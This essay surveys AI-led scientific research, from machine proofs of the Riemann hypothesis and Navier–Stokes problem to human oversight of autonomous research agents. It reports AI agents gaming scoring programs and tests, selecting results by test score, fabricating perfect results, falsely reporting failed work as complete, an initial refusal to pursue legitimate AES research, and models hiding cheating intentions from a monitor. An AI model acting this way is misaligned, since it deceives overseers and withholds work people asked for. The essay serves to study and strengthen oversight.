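| The 722 manuscripts | Mostly one prompt for each problem | Checks of many statements, and readable papers |
| Quantum Yang–Mills | Earlier researchers' work, on which the proof rests | Proper credit, and the mass gap |

People posed the famous problems, and Riemann posed his 167 years ago. Choosing which to try took little judgement once a system was strong enough to try them all, as OpenAI did with the Clay list. A model could certainly write new questions, but these results give no evidence about whether mathematicians would find them worth answering.

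Models can already state problems formally. Taylor gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model translate their own papers into Lean. That mathematician knows what the theorem was supposed to mean and can notice when the formal version differs. When a model has written a paper from a single prompt, there may be nobody who knows what was intended. Another model could compare the paper with the code, and would probably catch cases as obvious as the 38 that Xena counted. For long chains of new definitions, such as Axiom's, it would help if two groups wrote the definitions independently and proved that their versions agree.

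### Answers and explanations

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

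The distinction is useful, but saying that the problem remains unsolved goes too far. Schoenfeld's bound on the primes became a theorem as soon as the Riemann proof was complete, as did every other result that mathematicians had derived from the hypothesis. These results hold whether or not anybody can explain the proof, but applying its ideas to other problems has to wait until somebody can.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the November proofs by how well people have digested them. The Euler proof ranks first because it has a human-readable paper. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy, but its write-up needs more work. The Riemann proof ranks last because it exists only as Lean code, although Tao notes that it at least has a human author who can help explain it.

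Models already do some of the explaining. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and the inequality to 13 further statements in the language of classical number theory. The guide proves none of the 13 outright, though the Lean proof has no such gap. Two days of work is too little to show how far models can take this, and the 300,000-line edition is a far better starting point for the next attempt than the original was.

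Explaining a proof can be slow work for people even with AI's help. Tao (2026) wrote that the September Euler proof's authors had spent weeks turning arguments with a lot of AI input into an acceptable form, and that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas to him by telephone. Avigad and colleagues do point to AI results that the companies presented well, including OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function. Other mathematicians later built on both. So the October papers were probably unreadable as much because OpenAI hurried as because of any limit on what its model could write.

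Giving credit partly means finding earlier work, which models do well. GPT-5 had found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems a year before, so a model could presumably have assembled much of the history that the Yang–Mills committee found lacking. But a model could not have settled the Navier–Stokes dispute, because the relevant records belong to OpenAI and only the company can decide to open them.

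### Whether a solved problem is still useful

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) described how an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might do harm. Engineers and weather forecasters can already calculate flows well enough, so a proof in either direction would change little for them. The problem matters to mathematicians mainly because working on it produces new methods. If AI supplied an answer that taught nobody anything, the field could lose that source of progress.

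The unforced proofs suggest that the damage is not inevitable. OpenAI's answer left a harder version of the problem open, so Buckmaster and Alpöge had good reason to continue. That was partly luck, since some problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are themselves the goal and leave no harder version to solve.

The value of a formal proof is harder to judge when the theorem is already known, because nobody doubted the result. In 11 days, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who was already formalising a more modern proof by hand, praised the feat and continued his own work. Another team was formalising Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI version. The team tried to clean up the company's code but found that this took more effort than starting again, so they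 discarded it and wrote their own, with plenty of help from AI. Both projects wanted proofs that other mathematicians could read, reuse and generalise, which a proof checker does not test for.

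## Which steps were automated across the cases

Lean's users could certify the Riemann proof in a day, but a person had chosen the problem and suggested the approach. The table shows who did each of the seven research steps in this case and the other main cases. "Machine" or "Human" means one side did nearly all of a step once the study had begun, and "Shared" means both did a substantial part. Building, restocking and repairing equipment do not count toward these labels. In mathematics, the hypothesis is the approach, the experiment is the next argument to try, and carrying out the experiment is writing the proof.

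| System | Question | Hypothesis | Choice of experiment | Carrying out | Interpretation | True and new? | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| Liverpool robot | Human | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Human |
| Coscientist | Human | None needed | Machine | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| FunSearch | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Human |
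| A-Lab | Human | Shared | Machine | Machine | Shared | Shared | Human |
| The AI Scientist | Shared | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Shared |
| Kosmos | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| Rentosertib | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Co-Scientist (leukaemia) | Human | Machine | Shared | Human | Human | Shared | Human |
| Robin | Human | Machine | Shared | Human | Shared | Human | Human |
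| GPT-5 (protein recipe) | Human | Machine | Shared | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| GPT-5.4 (TEMPO) | Shared | Machine | Shared | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| Claude (binders) | Human | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Claude (ART) | Shared | Machine | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Anthropic's alignment agents | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Human |
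| Claude (Riemann) | Human | Shared | Shared | Machine | Shared | Shared | Human |
| OpenAI (Navier–Stokes) | Human | Machine | Shared | Machine | Machine | Shared | Human |
| OpenAI (722 manuscripts) | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Human |

Machines formed the hypothesis alone in 13 of the 18 cases. No machine by itself chose the question, established that the result was true and new, or judged the result's importance.

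The share of steps done by machine has not grown steadily over time. Adam did four steps alone in 2009, and Robin did one in 2026. Adam's task was narrow enough for its builders to automate everything between the question and the final check, while Robin worked on a human disease and needed people to do the lab work. A row with many "Machine" entries may therefore reflect a narrow task rather than a capable system.

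### A survey of 24 systems

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems, most of them built for research on AI itself. They recorded what each system's makers had disclosed:

| Disclosure | Systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people enter, such as choosing the topic or approving each step | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| How the makers selected the results they reported | 16 (67%) |
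| The random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

The 88 per cent figure doesn't show how much people mattered, because naming a topic counts the same as approving every step.

Nine of the systems fed their results back into the next step. In seven of them, an internal score or an automated reviewer determined that step. Another had a loop according to its makers, who didn't show how it worked. CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that used no language model, was the only one in which a physical measurement determined the next step. But the sample includes only five systems from outside AI research, and it leaves out GPT-5's protein work, which would probably have also qualified because measured yields guided each new round.

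Such labels are also hard to apply consistently. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, they agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the labels for released materials, 60 per cent for novelty checks and 50 per cent for the level of autonomy. People could disagree in the same way about the marks in the table of cases.

### Three explanations for the human steps

People may do a step because machines can't, because the laboratory lacks the equipment, or because they prefer to do it themselves. If machines can't do the step, attempts to automate it should fail. If the laboratory lacks the equipment, automation should work wherever that equipment has been installed. If people prefer to do the step themselves, automation should work where they have allowed it, or nobody should have tried it.

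In most of the 18 cases, nobody asked the machine to choose a research question. Machines have done so elsewhere, which suggests that humans kept this step by choice rather than because machines couldn't do it. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an updated version of Eve that identifies questions about yeast and recommends experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, by Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University, describes groups of agents that were given a field to work in but no scientific ideas, and found their own problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira report no major scientific error in the part of the work they have checked, though a full review would take them months.

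It is less clear that machines choose questions well. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 35 laboratories set topics and budgets for 936 agents and otherwise left them to work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared 456 automated runs with 152 leading conference papers and found that the systems often did not reach the key decisions people had made. However, this comparison measures resemblance to human decisions, and a second human team might also have decided differently.

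The availability of equipment best explains how much of the bench work people did. In a July 2026 test that 张 describes, a system called Biomni planned a whole gene-editing experiment, from the DNA to insert to the test of whether the insertion had worked, and left only the bench work to people. Adam, the Liverpool robot and A-Lab did their own bench work because somebody had built the equipment for it. Ability matters too, since King warns in the same article that protocols written by AI look complete but often need a person to troubleshoot them. A newer system, LabOS, monitors the bench through a scientist's smart glasses and warns when an experiment goes off course, but the scientist still does the bench work.

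The best explanation for why novelty checks were not automated is that systems cannot do them reliably, although people are unreliable at them too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, one automated tool found every copied claim in a test and about three-quarters of those pieced together from several papers. Another missed an earlier source that was not in its index. In a harder test on three million papers, models found less than a tenth of the most difficult targets. But people had forgotten the published solutions to ten Erdős problems until GPT-5 found them, and neither people nor machines could have looked up the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. Ding and colleagues found that many studies report no novelty check at all.

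People kept the final decision to accept results mainly by choice. Lean's kernels can check a long proof more reliably than any reader, yet people still decided when to announce the results. One reason is accountability. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, an objection that would still apply if the models were more reliable.

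Outside mathematics, people also have a practical reason to keep this step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in one test of complete scientific workflows, 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete.

### Human roles that have shrunk since 2023

People now supply less of the method. For FunSearch, they had to write most of a program and the code that scored it. The first AI Scientist, in 2024, needed a human-written template for each experiment, but its successor a year later did not.

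Experts also give less direction in some projects. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked Claude to try seriously to prove the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 sub-agents. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps. A number theorist guided the full proof three months later, so the earlier result does not show that experts no longer help.

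Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools that kept them closely involved, but produced little. When they stopped directing the agents, they got results within a day. This was not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that its alignment agents did worse when people told them which steps to follow.

Checking has become a larger part of scientists' work. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists cited in the same paper, 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

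### How much the verifier explains

Checks are far cheaper and quicker in mathematics than in biomedicine, as Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Grouping the 18 cases by their main verifier shows how far the machine's share follows this difference:

| Main verifier | Cases | Average number of steps marked "Machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or automatic score | FunSearch, alignment agents, Riemann, Navier–Stokes, 722 manuscripts | 3.2 |
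| Laboratory measurement of growth, yield, structure or binding | Adam, Liverpool robot, Coscientist, A-Lab, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, binders | 2.0 |
| Tests of biological function or in patients | Co-Scientist, Robin, ART, rentosertib | 0.8 |
| Experts reading a report | The AI Scientist, Kosmos | 4.0 |

The first three groups fit the expected pattern, though each is small and depends on the marks in the table of cases. The AI Scientist and Kosmos don't fit. Experts need a long time to check their reports, yet these systems did as many steps alone as any others. They work entirely in software, so they don't have to stop and wait for a person. When steps are easy to execute, a machine can do much of the work, but without a good verifier, no one can tell whether to believe the result.

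The Riemann proof is an exception in the other direction. It had an excellent verifier, but only one step was marked "Machine" because Alpöge worked on the argument with Claude. Adam also did more than would be expected given its noisy growth measurements, because it had been engineered for years to do one kind of experiment.

Two tests of systems that used Claude Opus 4.8 fit the idea that a verifier also improves the work itself. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton gave one system the research questions behind two conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. It ran hundreds of experiments, but the submissions' human authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). It settled on hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. (The judges were assessing rivals to their own papers, which may have made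 them strict.)

Google's ScientistTwo used the same model for coding and experiments, but the problems it was given came with datasets and automatic scoring. Its developers report that it improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems. The tasks and the surrounding software also differed, so automatic scoring may explain only part of the gap.

### Four kinds of error

A cheap verifier can still be a bad one, as the alignment agents showed when they exploited their scoring program. The cases contain three other kinds of error:

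| Error | Example | Who caught it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Adam took BCY1 for the gene of an enzyme | Adam's team | Before publication |
| Wrong identification | A-Lab took disordered materials for ordered ones | Outside chemists | Within days, but the correction took more than two years |
| Known result taken for new | Eight of Aletheia's 13 correct Erdős answers | Its own team | Before publication |
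| Overstated meaning | Robin's preprint announced "a novel treatment" | FutureHouse, which used more modest wording | About a year later, in the published paper |
| Overstated meaning | Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" ART | Outside biologists | Within days |
| Gamed score | Alignment agents worked out test answers from their scores | Anthropic's researchers | During the experiment |

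Teams caught errors early when they compared the output with known answers or watched how the system had reached it. Three errors reached readers before anyone caught them. Outside scientists found the errors in A-Lab's and Anthropic's work, and FutureHouse toned down its own claim. A-Lab's correction took the longest and required a new analysis of every X-ray pattern.

Ordinary peer review would not reliably catch the rest. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. Even a proof checker can accept a gamed result. In one project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Listing the proof's axioms would not reveal that shortcut.

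People caught every error listed in the table, but automated systems also catch some. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

### Successes without a denominator

A count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Some projects have published both:

| Project | Attempts | Successes, by the project's own measure | Share |
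|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | 13 | 2% |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | 500 | 44 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Claude's protein binders | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| Co-Scientist's single drugs for leukaemia | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | 63% |
| ScientistTwo | 107 | 86 | 80% |

These shares cannot be used to rank the systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because eight of the 13 were already in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. OpenAI's figure of 372 includes partial progress.

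Selecting promising cases beforehand can also raise the share that succeed. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), Google's Gemini picked the 500 sequence conjectures from 2,649, leaving out famous problems and favouring good candidates for automated proof. The 44 successes would be less than 2 per cent of the full list. Experts also picked Co-Scientist's eight drugs from its top candidates.

When the verifier makes mistakes, publishing only successes also hides how many of the published results are false. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drug ideas, 20 of which are right, using a test that passes every right idea and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If it publishes only the 20 right ideas and 49 wrong ones that pass, about 71 per cent of what it publishes will be wrong, and readers will have no way to calculate this. With a sound proof checker, leaving out failures would hide only how much effort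 the successes took.

One system collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and used automated grading to select 77 results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that experts reviewed only 15 of these, one of which was already known.

Collections of successes have the same weakness. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims of AI progress on open problems, 14 of them related to Erdős, but does not treat the list as a definitive count of problems solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, all with Lean proofs. These results would show a success rate of ten out of ten only if someone had chosen the ten problems before the model started.

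### ARIA's virtual worlds and real laboratories

Tests with invented laws avoid some of these problems, because the laws can't be in the literature and the testers know how many there are to find. In the tests that Rowstron and Chadha ran for the funding agency ARIA, their agent Albert had up to 24 hours to explore each of five virtual worlds.

Albert uses separate agents to write hypotheses, choose between them and run experiments, which makes it easier to see which step went wrong when a run fails. People chose the task and built the worlds, and the models did everything from forming hypotheses to interpreting the results.

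The results varied greatly by subject. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law in a world about cause and effect, while GPT-5.5 missed one, but in the chemistry world GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini found only two. Reporting the best of three runs raises the scores. For example, a model with a 30 per cent chance of finding every law in one run would have a 66 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. In some early runs, agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so the team had to isolate the runs from one another.

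In a second test, the models had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. Rowstron and Chadha made 50 attempts with each combination of model and set-up, and report the whole spread of results instead of only the best. The models did little better when they could write code or carry over general advice from earlier attempts. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

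ARIA is also funding tests in real laboratories. It chose 12 projects from 245 applications, and they share £6 million over nine months, according to ARIA's *AI in Science*. ARIA's call for proposals, *AI Scientist*, required applicants to state how much human involvement they expected. Each team must attempt one problem that it expects its system to solve and another that will probably be hard for the system. If ARIA publishes both sets of results, the record will include failures that the teams predicted.

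## What the record implies for overseeing AI-led research

In nearly all the cases so far, people chose the question and a machine worked on it. In an AI-led research agenda, the system also chooses the sub-questions and the next studies. If a baker asks why the loaves are dense, the system can vary the temperature and stop when it has an answer. If the baker asks only for better bread, the system might study yeast for a month, then switch to flour because of one early result. That switch affects what the bakery learns afterwards, and someone who approved the experiments one at a time might never notice it.

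Some projects already work partly this way. The agents that found the ART array opened their own tasks, and the society of 936 agents chose its own studies within topics that people had set. People can still oversee such work by approving the objective and how it is measured, checking the claims, keeping a provenance record, authorising physical action, and deciding what to publish.

### Approving the objective and its measure

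Anthropic's alignment agents raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem, which shows how a measure can fail. A system can also drift away from a good objective. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version discussed there scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker variants with fewer rounds.

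Claude at first declined to look for a better attack on AES, saying that improvement was impossible. After some prompting, it looked for simple attacks and then proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher told it to stay with AES and find something worth publishing. Within days it had the main idea for an attack on the seven-round variant that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. If Claude had chosen what to work on, it might have given up on AES.

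The value of human approval is open to question. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposed rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The researchers who chose the alignment agents' measure did so in good faith and predicted none of the agents' tricks.

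Approval can still work if people treat it as provisional. They can keep a second test hidden from the system, much as the alignment team did when it tried the agents' methods on new kinds of data. They can also require new approval whenever the system changes its question or its measure. In the AES project, that rule would have caught the proposed change of cipher but not the search for easy attacks, which only somebody following the work could notice.

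### Checking claims independently

Several of the errors in the record got past humans who were already in the loop, which is the safeguard usually recommended. Members of the A-Lab team fitted some of the X-ray patterns by hand, and *Nature* published the results before outside chemists showed what was wrong. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in 60 hours. The researcher working with Claude was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

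The chemists who caught A-Lab's errors had taken no part in the work and knew the older literature. They could test the claims because the team had published its graphs. A human overseer who lacks that knowledge or never sees the evidence adds little protection against such errors.

Human oversight may also weaken over time. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) warn that researchers who hand their work to agents may lose the skills they need to check it. They argue that nobody is fully responsible for an error if the result is too complicated for the person nominally in charge to understand. They suggest naming one team member as an "AI guarantor" who answers for the AI's contributions. This would make clear who is accountable, but a guarantor who can't follow the work won't catch its mistakes.

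Thorough checking takes a lot of time. Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so experts would probably have been quicker. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises a more extreme possibility, that AI will produce results so far beyond human understanding that people can neither verify nor control them.

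However, people could verify the Riemann proof without understanding it, and the same is true of some attacks in cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The post adds that the AES result is harder to check, because even a formal proof would depend on how somebody had worded the theorem.

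Supervisors could therefore ask an AI-led project to supply an easily run test with each claim where one exists, and label the other claims provisional until somebody has checked them. However, a system that favours checkable questions will neglect some that matter more. King thinks people are still better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, which is a reason to keep people involved in choosing questions.

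### Keeping a provenance record

A finished paper may not show how a system arrived at its results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested version 2 of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four hidden faults. The test used an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so that it could not have appeared in the underlying models' training data.

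| Possible fault | What Luo and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Agent Laboratory took the first four of the 20 on the list in 82% of its selections. The AI Scientist's share of picks from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47% when it could see a reference score for each dataset. |
| Training on the test data | Neither system did this, but both sometimes used part of the data or made up their own, and some papers did not mention it. |
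| Choosing a flattering measure | There was no sign of this, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. |
| Choosing what to report by its test score | Both systems did this. |

The made-up data could have badly misled a reader. In one experiment, the team deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a legitimate method could score only about 80 or 70 per cent. In three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent.

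To investigate the last fault, Luo and colleagues took five attempts at a project and reversed their test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that attempt 49 per cent of the time, but never chose it with the original scores. Researchers are supposed to hold back the test data until the end, because picking the best of many test scores favours attempts that scored well by luck.

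The team then asked a language model to audit projects, half of which contained a fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, catching 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagging 30 per cent of the sound ones. The team had planted some of the faults, and natural ones might be harder to find. But the auditor was a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

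False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 papers were faulty, this auditor would flag about eight of them, along with 27 sound papers. A flag would therefore justify having a person check the paper, but not rejecting it.

Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every paper that an AI system writes. Laboratories may resist, because a full log contains unpublished ideas, and the Copenhagen team's experience shows why they might worry about who sees them. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, propose a compromise: a laboratory's own institution would oversee its work closely, and outside monitors would see only combined, anonymous figures unless there was a serious incident. Monitors could use these figures to detect a rise in accidents, but not to find out that one paper had used the wrong data. A journal's reviewers would need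 confidential access to the full log to catch that kind of error.

Keeping such logs is feasible. Ding and colleagues point out that Adam and related systems recorded their hypotheses in a form other programs could read, so people could trace each claim to its origin.

### When output outgrows its reviewers

How much reviewers can check depends on four quantities. If $R$ reviewers each have $h$ hours a year, and $N$ results each take $c$ hours to check, the share they can check is

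$$\frac{R\,h}{N\,c}$$

The AES result gives a rough value for a hard case. Two people working for four weeks of 40 hours come to 320 hours. With 1,600 working hours a year each, 20 reviewers could check 100 such results. Suppose that AI then doubles the number of results every year, while the number of reviewers grows by 10 per cent a year:

| Year | Results | Reviewers | Share they can check | Hours per check that would let them keep up |
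|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100% | 320 |
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 55% | 176 |
| 2 | 400 | 24 | 30% | 97 |
| 3 | 800 | 27 | 17% | 53 |

Hiring alone would not close the gap, because the number of reviewers would also have to double every year. Instead, the time per check would have to fall by 45 per cent a year. Proof checkers have already cut it by far more than that in mathematics, but nobody knows how to cut it in drug research, where a check may mean a year-long trial.

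An automated auditor can help reviewers choose what to read. In year 3, reviewers can check 133 of the 800 results. If 10 per cent of the results are faulty and the reviewers choose at random, they will find about 13 of the 80 faults. If they choose from the results that Luo and colleagues' auditor would flag, they will find about 30. About 50 faults still get through, even assuming that the reviewers catch every fault in the results they check.

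Random checks are still worth doing because they show how often errors occur, though the estimate can be imprecise. If reviewers check 30 results at random and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

### Authorising physical action

An explosion can't be undone the way a false claim can be retracted. Tang and colleagues argue that developers should therefore prioritize safeguards over autonomy. They would limit an agent to a fixed set of actions, start it on well-understood, low-risk tasks, and give it more freedom as it meets safety targets. For the most dangerous tools, they suggest that a committee of experts might have to approve each use.

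They also want people to judge whole sequences of actions, since each step can be harmless on its own. A user could ask an agent for several harmless chemicals that are dangerous when combined, and someone approving each request separately would see nothing wrong.

This argument does not come from an experiment, and the record supports it only indirectly. The robots' physical mistakes were mostly minor, such as an air bubble in an instrument or overfilled wells. But people had restricted what those robots could do, so their record is weak evidence of how a system with more freedom would behave.

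Approval also takes time, as Tang and colleagues accept, and some experiments move too fast for it. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a crack that spreads through a material at one micrometre per second. An instrument that follows the crack in steps of a tenth of a micrometre has a tenth of a second per step. With a safety factor of ten, the system must measure, decide and move within 10 milliseconds, which is much too short for a person to approve anything.

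The solution is to approve limits instead of individual actions. Le Houx proposes this for large shared facilities, such as the X-ray and neutron sources where visiting scientists typically get 48 to 96 hours. On a scale from 0 to 5, a level 3 system looks for features the scientist specified, within agreed physical and safety limits, and returns control to a person if the data fall outside what its model can handle. A level 4 system plans work across many samples, but a person can veto major changes. Before a facility allows this, somebody must make a detailed case that the system is safe, because those who certified it would share the liability if it wrecked the equipment.

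Le Houx would stop short of level 5, at which a system forms its own hypotheses and tests them without human intervention, calling it an "unacceptable operational risk" for a shared facility. Failures are expensive, and every visitor brings a different experiment, so nobody can test the system on all of them beforehand. A laboratory that owns its equipment and repeats one kind of experiment could reasonably accept more risk.

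Le Houx's example of level 5 is A-Lab, but A-Lab needed people at several steps. Its record therefore can't show how often a level 5 system would fail, so the case against full autonomy at shared facilities depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Deciding what to publish

Two sets of results in cryptography show why people should decide on publication case by case. Claude's attack on HAWK uses a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

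Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it, with working code, in late July. HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard, so no one was relying on it. The designers withdrew it, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a post for the security company Entrust, concludes that the evaluation process worked. Publishing the attack did little harm here and let everyone check the result.

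The second set affects cryptography that people use every day. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will not publish their methods. The details could help attackers before everyone has switched to safer systems, and the companies expect to finish their own switch only in the first half of 2027.

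Outsiders can't check the claims by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models found encryption flaws, because the companies name no affected algorithm. The official accounts are also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

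Holding back the methods is still defensible for a limited time. Users mainly need to know what to switch to, and the companies say that the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography do not share the weaknesses. But two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, so others may soon find them too, and secrecy can only delay that. Outside cryptographers could check the findings in confidence, and the companies could commit to a date for releasing the methods. The public would then have to take less on trust.

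Hosseini and colleagues suggest that scientists may decide not to fully automate decisions about publishing articles. The cryptography cases support this, since the right choice depended as much on who was using the system as on the mathematics. A milder problem with publishing too quickly, as with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, is that other people have to do the checking.

### Honest error and the pursuit of a score

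Most of the errors in the record, including A-Lab's, were honest. A system that pursues its score is harder to oversee, because it goes on searching until something gets past the check. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of bad results. A single honest error has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. If a system submits ten different bad results, and the check is equally likely to catch each, the chance that at least one gets through is

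$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

The alignment agents are the clearest example among the earlier cases. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how such behaviour spreads between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

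Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could also read a shared record of their teammates' code:

| What agents saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

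The rates come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on checking. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

The agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone. They often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating. Telling agents in a single sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests had a similar effect. When Vaid told lone agents this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Many seem to have treated acceptance as permission, even though the rules said otherwise. This is a stronger reason to word briefs carefully than to expect agents to hide plans from their supervisors.

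The timing of warnings also mattered. When a teammate's cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

These findings complicate the case for provenance records, because agents that can all read the same log may learn the same cheat from it. A sensible arrangement would reserve the full log for auditors and show agents only work that has passed its checks, though Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading. Auditors also need a record of both what agents did and the reasons they gave. In earlier research that Vaid cites, developers trained models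 to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag, and the models kept cheating while hiding their intentions.

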